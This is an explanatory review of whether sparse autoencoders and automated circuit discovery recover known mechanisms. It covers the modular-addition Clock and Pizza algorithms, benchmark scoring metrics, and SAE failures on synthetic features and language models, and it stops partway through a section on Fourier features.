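# Whether sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery rediscover known algorithmic mechanisms

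## Known mechanisms in small networks and how their recovery is scored

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, including what intermediate quantities it computes, where it holds them, and which of its parts use them. Training produces a large set of numbers, the network's weights, but no description of what they do. Researchers at first worked out such descriptions by hand, one small behaviour at a time, and have since built tools that automate part of the work. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal vectors into a long list of candidate features, and automated circuit discovery picks out the connections that a task depends on.

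It is hard to check the output of these tools on a large language model because nobody has a correct description of the model to compare it with. For some small networks, researchers do know the algorithm, either because they worked out in detail what the network runs or because they wrote the algorithm in themselves. They can run a tool without giving it this algorithm, called the reference mechanism, and then compare the tool's output with it. There are no settled rules for such comparisons yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, proposes toy models with known mechanisms as one part of future benchmarks, and leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

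### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in these tests are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and whole numbers in the main example below. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds to that vector. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence with weights that depend on the tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are called neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible output. The network's answer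 is the output with the highest logit.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one place for one input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction or small subspace of its activations. Features need not align with individual neurons. A network can store more features than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these overlapping features.

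We can also draw the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and each edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to carry out a given task.

### Addition on a circle

The standard example of a known mechanism comes from a small transformer that adds. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received the two numbers and an equals sign, and its answer was read at the equals sign. It had 128-dimensional activations, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy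 on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained weights do. The method resembles adding hours on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the hand has gone round. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the Clock algorithm. It has three steps.

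In the embedding step, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. The point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), are the Fourier features of a. Adding 113 to a takes the point through k full turns and back to where it started, so the wrap-around needs no special treatment.

The network next has to add the two angles, and it has only the coordinates to work with. School trigonometry supplies the rule:

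cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Each term multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Nanda and colleagues attribute this multiplication to the attention heads and the MLP together. An attention head can approximately multiply because its attention weights depend on the input and scale the vectors it moves. Two of the four heads appeared to work this way at one frequency each, while the other two amplified the embedded sines and cosines.

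The last step gives every candidate answer c a score, again by a trigonometric identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output matrices can hold them as fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b modulo 113. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds the results.

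In the sum 100 + 20 at frequency 14, the number 100 lies at 14 × 100/113 turns. Removing the whole turns leaves 44/113 of a turn, or about 140 degrees, with coordinates −0.768 and 0.640. The number 20 lies at about 172 degrees, with coordinates −0.990 and 0.139. The first identity gives (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) ≈ 0.67 and the second gives about −0.74. These are the coordinates of the point at 312 degrees, where the number 7 lies at this frequency.

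A single frequency, however, can barely distinguish the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the number 15 nearly coincides with the correct answer, 7, and scores 0.998 compared with 1 for 7. The table shows how the other frequencies in this network separate the correct answer from two wrong ones.

| Frequency k | Score for c = 7 (correct) | Score for c = 15 | Score for c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
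| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With equal weights, no wrong answer scores higher than c = 23, which scores 2.59. The trained network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally, but in both cases the waves all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

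### The evidence for the algorithm, and its revisions

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to split the embedding matrix into waves of different frequencies, and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of five, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The researchers then multiplied together the two matrices that lead from the neurons to the logits. The product consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, with a residual below 0.55% of its norm. Along each direction, the neurons' activations followed cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and a single such term explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

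Periodic activations could be a by-product of something else, so ablations, which remove part of a network's computation to see how its performance changes, are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one key frequency from the logits, the network's loss (its measure of error) rose markedly. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, and the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

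The evidence is weaker for the middle of the computation. A formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, but a good fit does not show the steps by which the network computes the product of a and b. In published notes titled *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a researcher accepts the paper's analysis of the output side but doubts whether it explains in detail how the two numbers combine.

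Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them did not fit the Clock algorithm. In a transformer with constant attention weights, the network averages the two embedded points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and the line through it and the centre identifies the sum. They named this the Pizza algorithm, after the slices it cuts the disc into. Its logits carry an additional factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the correct answer has a smaller margin over the others when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle and their average falls near the centre. In the network they examined most closely, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

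Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not occur naturally. They compared hundreds of trained networks of several designs and re-examined the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. In that network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They also proved that the Clock's angle sum cannot appear at that stage if the neurons have a certain simple form, and checked that trained networks meet this condition.

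All sides agree on the circles in the embedding and the near-circular arrangement of the logits, but they dispute what reaches the neurons in between. A tool that recovers sines and cosines of a from the embedding has therefore found something well established. But it would be rash to penalize a tool for failing to find cos(w(a+b)) immediately after the attention heads, since the network may never compute it there.

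The reference answer used for scoring is also specific to one network, because networks trained on the same task can learn different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting weights, and each learned three or four key frequencies; one used 2, 9, 19 and 31. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks without attention that add modulo 23. Each of the 512 neurons learned a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all eleven possible frequencies.

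A reference mechanism may look absent when the network is analysed in the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the choice of Fourier transform. Replacing each non-zero number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number modulo 113, turns multiplication into addition. In a Fourier transform over these logarithms, the embedding is sparse and the neurons fall into groups by frequency. If a tool had been scored against the earlier description, a correct result could have counted as a failure.

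### Where reference mechanisms come from

The addition network is one of those that researchers reverse-engineered after ordinary training. It is a useful test because nobody planned its mechanism, so it has whatever untidiness training produces. However, the accepted account of such a mechanism can change, as described above. This also happened with networks that multiply permutations. One group of researchers had extended the Fourier account to them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Stander and colleagues then found circuits based on cosets, the sets formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed group element.

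Language models offer reference circuits that people found by hand for narrow tasks. The best known concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". These circuits are attractive because they come from models that people have used. But they are incomplete, so a tool that returns an additional edge may have made a mistake or found one that the human analysts missed. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the published circuits alongside competing ones without presuming that the published ones are better.

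Building the mechanism into the network avoids the uncertainty. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench, a set of more realistic transformers with known circuits. The reference circuits are correct by construction, but it is still unclear whether a tool that does well on these networks will do well on networks that nobody designed.

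Behaviour alone does not show how good a reference circuit is. Geng and colleagues ran ten InterpBench circuits with everything outside them replaced, and the circuits gave the same answers as their full networks on 97% to 100% of fresh inputs. The hand-found circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences scored 99%. By this measure it looks as good as the InterpBench circuits, which are correct by construction, but no one can show that it is complete.

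### Variables and wiring

A tool can recover a network's variables or its wiring. The variables are the intermediate quantities that the network computes, such as cos(wa), and the directions that hold them. The wiring is which components pass information to which. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate variables, while circuit discovery methods usually produce candidate wiring.

In the addition network, neither the edge list nor the list of Fourier features contains the other. The wiring is almost trivial, since the embedding feeds four heads, the heads feed one MLP, and the MLP feeds the logits. A complete edge list would include nothing about circles, and the list of Fourier features doesn't show which heads multiply the features and which only make them larger. In a deep language model, the wiring is far less obvious and carries much more of the explanation. Identifying the nodes is not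 enough there because, as Geng and colleagues point out, two circuits may keep the same components and differ in which of them feed each other.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) builds this division into a benchmark for language models. One track tests how well methods locate the components and edges behind a task. The other tests how well they locate a specific variable inside an activation, such as the carried 1 in a two-digit sum. Each track has its own scores, so a method's rank on one is weak evidence of its rank on the other.

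Neither track measures the next step, which is explaining what a component does once a tool has located it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* observes that existing methods mostly automate locating components and leave explaining them to people.

### Scores for learned vectors

When the true feature directions are known, they can be compared with the dictionary of vectors that a sparse autoencoder has learned, one for each of its units, called latents. The obvious measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 Conjecture report by Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, combines these comparisons into one number, the mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). MMCS is the highest cosine similarity between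 each true feature and any learned vector, averaged over the true features. Taking the maximum allows for the autoencoder learning the right vectors in any order, possibly along with extra ones.

For example, if the true features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an autoencoder might learn (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The best match for the first feature has cosine 1 and the best match for the second has cosine 0.8, so the MMCS is their mean, 0.9.

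Now suppose that the autoencoder had learned (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1) instead. The diagonal vector is the best match for both true features, with a similarity of 0.71 to each, so the MMCS is 0.71 even though the autoencoder has not separated the features. One latent blends them and the other matches neither. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, guards against this by pairing each latent with at most one feature before it averages. The diagonal vector can then match only one feature, the other feature gets 0, and the score drops to 0.35.

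An average also doesn't show how the matches are distributed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also count the features with a match above 0.8. A threshold like this helps because even random vectors match features to some degree. If the 3,200 learned vectors in their 100-dimensional set-up were replaced with random ones, a typical feature would still have a best match of about a third.

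These scores all differ from reconstruction quality, which an autoencoder's training improves directly. Reconstruction quality is usually measured by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Conjecture already warned in its report that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well and still recover the features poorly, particularly when training puts too little pressure on it to use few latents at a time.

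When researchers don't know a feature's true direction but can tell which inputs contain the feature, they can treat a latent as a classifier that marks the feature as present whenever the latent is active. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of inputs containing the feature on which the latent is active. If 20 of 100 inputs contain the feature, and the latent is active on ten inputs, nine of which contain it, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Both measures are necessary because a latent can have perfect precision by being active on a single correct input, or perfect recall by being active on every input.

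Precision and recall work well for properties that are either present or absent, such as membership of a coset, but poorly for Fourier features. The cosine of a number varies smoothly between −1 and 1, so any cut-off between "present" and "absent" would be arbitrary. For the addition network, comparing directions or fitting waves to a latent's activations makes more sense.

### Scores for edges

Circuit discovery methods commonly score each edge by importance, and the user keeps the edges above some threshold. If the true circuit is known, one can compute precision and recall for the kept edges, but the result depends on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold, plotting the share of edges in the true circuit that are kept against the share of other edges that are kept. The area under the curve, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5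 for a random one.

For example, a method might give five edges these scores: A 0.9, C 0.7, B 0.6, D 0.2 and E 0.1. Only A and B belong to the true circuit. As the threshold falls, A is included first, which recovers half of the true edges and no false ones. C comes next, adding a third of the false edges. B then completes the circuit, and the false edges D and E come last. The ROC curve has height 0.5 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 0.83. This area is also the fraction of pairs of one true and one false edge in which the true edge scores higher. Here that is five of six, since only B and C are in the wrong order.

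Mueller and colleagues trained one model in their benchmark to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and used AUROC for that model. Random scores gave an AUROC of 0.44, so small differences from 0.5 mean little.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when the circuit is a tiny part of the network. Suppose a network has 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, and a threshold that captures all 10 true edges also lets in 5% of the false ones. The ROC curve looks excellent at that point, but 50 of the 60 selected edges are wrong.

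### Intervention tests

The scores so far compare a tool's output with an answer key, whereas an intervention test changes something in the network itself. The basic operation, activation patching, runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with its value from another input, and measures how the output changes. If the output does not change, that activation carried nothing that mattered to the difference between the two inputs. Some researchers substitute zeros or an average instead, but Mueller and colleagues note that a value from a real input has the advantage of being one the component could actually have produced.

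To test whether a network's features encode a variable in a proposed algorithm, researchers patch the network and the algorithm in parallel. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the algorithm carries a 1 for 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, and a 0 for 30 + 47. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. Researchers make the same replacement in the network by patching the features thought to hold the carry. If the network also answers 32, this supports the claim that those features hold the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the two outputs agree.

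To test wiring, one keeps a circuit and patches everything outside it. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the gap between the logits of two competing answers, and "nothing" means the network with every component patched. If the gap is 5 for the whole network, −1 for nothing and 3.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. Larger circuits usually score higher, so the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve by its area. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a public competition that scored circuits in the same way.

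Faithfulness in this sense is behavioural. It measures how closely a circuit, or a model that stands in for the network, reproduces the network's outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the circuit or model to reach those outputs by the same intermediate steps. A lookup table of all 12,769 sums would match the addition network's answers perfectly, but it would not compute them with sines as the network does. Researchers can test for both kinds of faithfulness when they know the reference mechanism.

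Faithfulness is flawed even as a measure of behaviour, because patching everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, putting them in conditions that never occur in the intact network. Geng and colleagues altered known circuits to produce many variants of equal size, and looked for pairs in which the more faithful variant matched the network's answers less often on new inputs. On the ten InterpBench networks, 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs showed such reversals when the patches came from other inputs. When the patches were zeros, the rate rose to 70% on two of the networks. They then took 100 persistent reversals from across all their tasks and corrected 96 by restoring some of the original signals. They judged faithfulness against another behavioural measure, agreement between outputs under patching, so a circuit that scores higher on both may still compute its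 answers differently from the network.

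## Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each of a network's activations as a sum of a few of them. The easiest way to test the method is to train an SAE on artificial activations, without a network. An experimenter picks some directions, adds up a few at a time to make each activation, and checks whether the trained SAE finds the original directions.

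### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and a decoder, which turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. Each column of D is the dictionary vector of one latent. The function σ, which is ReLU in the original design, sets most latents to zero.

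Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in a plane, and the encoder and decoder both use exactly these vectors, without offsets. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.74). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves one latent with the correct value, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. If the first feature is also active, with strength 1, the activation becomes (0, 1.74) and the dot products are 0, 1.5 and −1.5, so the SAE fails to detect the first feature and gives the second a value of 1.5 instead of 2.

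The standard training loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent, and the constant λ sets its strength. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If one feature is active with strength v and its latent has the right direction, the loss is (v − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = v − λ/2. The latent's value is therefore always slightly too small. Several newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways:

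- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs. The average is still k, but one input may use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU leaves a latent unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs add up the reconstruction errors of nested parts of the dictionary, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on. The early latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, which pushes common and general features into them.

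All of these designs assume that each feature is a fixed direction, that an activation is the sum of its active features' directions multiplied by their strengths, and that only a few features are active at once. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state these assumptions formally and add that strengths are never negative. The Fourier features of the addition network fit these assumptions poorly, since a cosine is negative about half the time and almost never zero. Artificial data can be built to satisfy every assumption, so if an SAE fails on it, the way a network represents features can't be the reason.

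### Recovering 3,200 chosen directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. In their first setting, each direction was independently active in 0.625% of samples, so a sample contained 20 active directions on average. They matched the SAEs to this data by giving them 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider a fairly good reconstruction, but they recovered almost none of the 3,200 known directions. With BatchTopK, only 3 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned vector. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents for every sample makes training less likely to settle on a different representation.

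In the second setting, some directions were active much more often than others, as in language models. The most common were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Such rare directions contribute almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn latents for them.

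SAEs have done better in other artificial tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated Conjecture's 2022 experiment and confirmed that SAEs with an L1 penalty recover the features almost perfectly if λ is in a certain range and there are enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a BatchTopK SAE learned all 50 mutually orthogonal features exactly. Tang and colleagues packed 1,000 features into 768 dimensions, and three designs recovered about 84% of them by a stricter standard (a similarity above 0.95).

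A rough calculation accounts for part of the difference. An encoder that reads a feature by projecting onto that feature's direction also picks up a small contribution from every other active feature. If m features of equal strength are active in d dimensions and their directions are random, the combined size of these contributions is typically √(m/d) times the feature's own contribution.

| Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Interference | Recovered |
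|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 (right angles) | All, by BatchTopK with the correct L0 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 0.11 | 84–85% by TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka; 0% by ReLU and JumpReLU |
| 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 99.9% by TopK; almost none by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |

At 0.45, an encoder with perfectly correct directions would still often mistake interference for a feature. Theory also supports this. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number active. A method that searches for the best sparse explanation of each activation can do this with nearly linear growth, but an SAE's encoder does not perform that search.

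Interference can't be the only cause, though, because TopK recovered nearly everything in the hardest row. The 0% for ReLU and JumpReLU in the middle row is also odd. Their average best matches were 0.21 and 0.24, barely above the roughly 0.15 that 16,000 random vectors would reach. Elsewhere JumpReLU does about as well as BatchTopK, so the training settings are a more likely cause than the design.

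### Dictionary width and L0

In all three rows of the table, the SAE had at least as many latents as there were features. A language model's number of features is unknown and probably larger than any dictionary, so nobody can arrange this for a real model. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, therefore uses a dictionary that is deliberately too small. Its data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and the recommended SAE has 4,096 latents. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

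A narrow SAE trained to minimize squared error learns some latents that blend features. When a feature without its own latent often occurs with one that has a latent, mixing some of the first into the second's dictionary vector lowers the average error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) roughly assumes instead that a narrow SAE would learn only the 4,096 most frequent features, and it uses the first 4,096 true directions as the dictionary of the perfect SAE it builds for comparison.

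Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the L0 of their SAEs from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, recall increased and precision fell, and no value made both high. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained information that a linear classifier could read but that the SAEs failed to find without labels.

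The benchmark also includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next. This is closer to a search over latents, which an ordinary encoder doesn't perform. These SAEs explained more variance than any other design but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features even less well. A more flexible encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations from the wrong features.

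The best design is still unsettled. Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAEs on this benchmark, and TopK had the highest mean-max cosine similarity, 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100. Matryoshka had the lowest, 0.31 and 0.38. The two groups used different scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka loss to revive latents that had stopped activating, so each study's ranking depends as much on the training recipe as on the design.

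Setting L0 too low can make an SAE's latents mix features even when there are enough latents. In their earlier study, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created five features, with two active on average, and positively correlated one of them with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four features each gained a component of the fifth. When the correlation was negative instead, this component was negative.

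In an experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training did not fully repair the latents. Too high an L0 also caused latents to mix features, but many latents stayed correct.

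For language models the true L0 is unknown. The researchers used the average similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors as a partial substitute. In their artificial data this similarity was lowest at the true L0, because mixed latents share components. On two small language models it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs were also best at detecting labelled concepts near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

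### When the data do not single out one answer

In some apparent failures, it is unclear which features the SAE should have learned. Suppose each input has one shape, circle or square, and one colour, red or green, and a network stores them in a plane. Circle points east, square west, red north and green south. If shape and colour always have the same strength A, every activation lies on one of four diagonals. An SAE could use the four original directions, with two latents active at value A, for an L1 penalty proportional to 2A. It could also give each combination, such as "red circle", its own latent, with only one active at a time, at value √2·A, or about 1.41A. Both versions reconstruct the data perfectly, but the second has the lower loss because its L1 penalty is smaller. SAEs trained on such data mostly learn directions for combinations.

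This is not obviously a mistake. The SAE receives only the activations, and four features that never occur together could equally have produced these four diagonals. Nothing in the data shows that east and north are the true directions. On this view, the SAE has found a good description, and the experimenter's labels were arbitrary.

The objection is weaker when the data contain evidence for the original features. If the strengths of shape and colour vary independently between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square, but the average L1 penalty is still lower for the diagonals (0.94 compared with 1.00), and SAEs learn the combinations even more cleanly. If three quarters of the inputs also contain only a shape or only a colour, many activations lie exactly on the original directions, and the penalty is lower for these (0.63 compared with 0.77). SAEs then find the original directions more often,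 but still not reliably. Because the loss is now lower for the original features, the remaining failures come from training that gets stuck.

### Spurious minima and lost values

Tang and colleagues give a small example of how this happens. Two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents. The first latent responds to both features and has the dictionary vector (½, ½). The second is dead, meaning that it never activates. Each feature on its own has a squared error of ½, for a total of 1. No change to the decoder alone reduces this error, and neither does any small change to the encoder alone. A single working latent can't bring the total below 1, whatever its weights, and the dead latent receives no training signal that would reactivate it.

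Tang and colleagues proved that such spurious minima are common. One exists for every division of the features among the latents in which some latent gets more than one feature, provided the encoder can realise that division. Hierarchies among features produce a related problem called feature absorption, in which a latent for "dog" fails to respond to border collies because another latent responds to them instead. Tang and colleagues also showed that an SAE can reach almost zero loss with dictionary vectors that match none of the true features. Better optimisation would not help in that case, because the loss is already almost zero.

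These proofs cover features so rare that, on average, at most one is active at a time. About ten are active in the group's benchmark, so the theory explains the benchmark results only by analogy. The remedies' results are some evidence for the theory. Restarting dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Tying a few latents to known features raised BatchTopK's recovery of the other features from 84.8% to 89.4%, but this requires knowing some features in advance.

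An SAE can have the correct feature directions and still produce incorrect latent values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the correct directions produces latent values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it gives the second feature, which is the strongest, a lower value than the first, and it gives the third a value of 0. The overlapping directions cause this shrinkage, not an L1 penalty.

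Cui and colleagues proved that an SAE fully recovers the features when they are so sparse that practically every input contains at most one. If there are exactly as many latents as features, this is the only solution. They also show that, in general, the error in reconstructing activations differs from the error in reconstructing the features, and that training can reduce only the first.

### Random controls on language models

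Without known features, researchers judge SAEs on language models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative these scores are by deliberately restricting SAEs. They froze the decoder at random vectors, froze the encoder at random weights, or required each dictionary vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They got the idea for the last control from observing an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of training, most of its dictionary vectors had hardly moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

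They compared these SAEs on several measures. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

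| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their controls match trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons on two models, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance every time, on sparse probing 21 times and on causal editing 20 times. The near-random decoder, the most successful control, is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated direction. Two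 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this control still has plenty of room to learn.

The result for the fully frozen decoder is harder to dismiss, because its vectors were never trained and it still came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on sparse probing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a news topic by chance. TopK did very well on artificial data but had no such advantage here, and its frozen versions scored close to the trained one.

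Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random versions. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

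An SAE can find structure in a random network even though the network has learned nothing. If the inputs are sums of a few feature directions, multiplying them by a random matrix produces sums of a few new directions, with the same features active. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore correctly describe the input words. Heap and colleagues distinguished random from trained models by counting how many different tokens activated each latent. Most latents in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as expected if the network had computed those features from its input.

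## Fourier features in modular addition networks

The Fourier features of the addition network are not sparse, since every number has a position on every circle. Simple geometry predicts much of what an SAE would do with them. Experiments are scarcer, and most use artificial circles or language models instead of the addition network.

### A circle and a sparse dictionary

The figures in this part and the next are derived, not measured. Suppose the activation for a single frequency is the point (cos θ, sin θ), with all angles equally common. A latent cannot be negative, so the cosine needs two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the sine needs two more. With the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), these four latents rebuild every point exactly, and they form the dictionary that someone who knows the Clock algorithm would hope to find. At 140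 degrees, for instance, the point is (−0.77, 0.64), so the minus-cosine latent is 0.77, the plus-sine latent is 0.64, and the other two are zero. Two latents are active at almost every angle.

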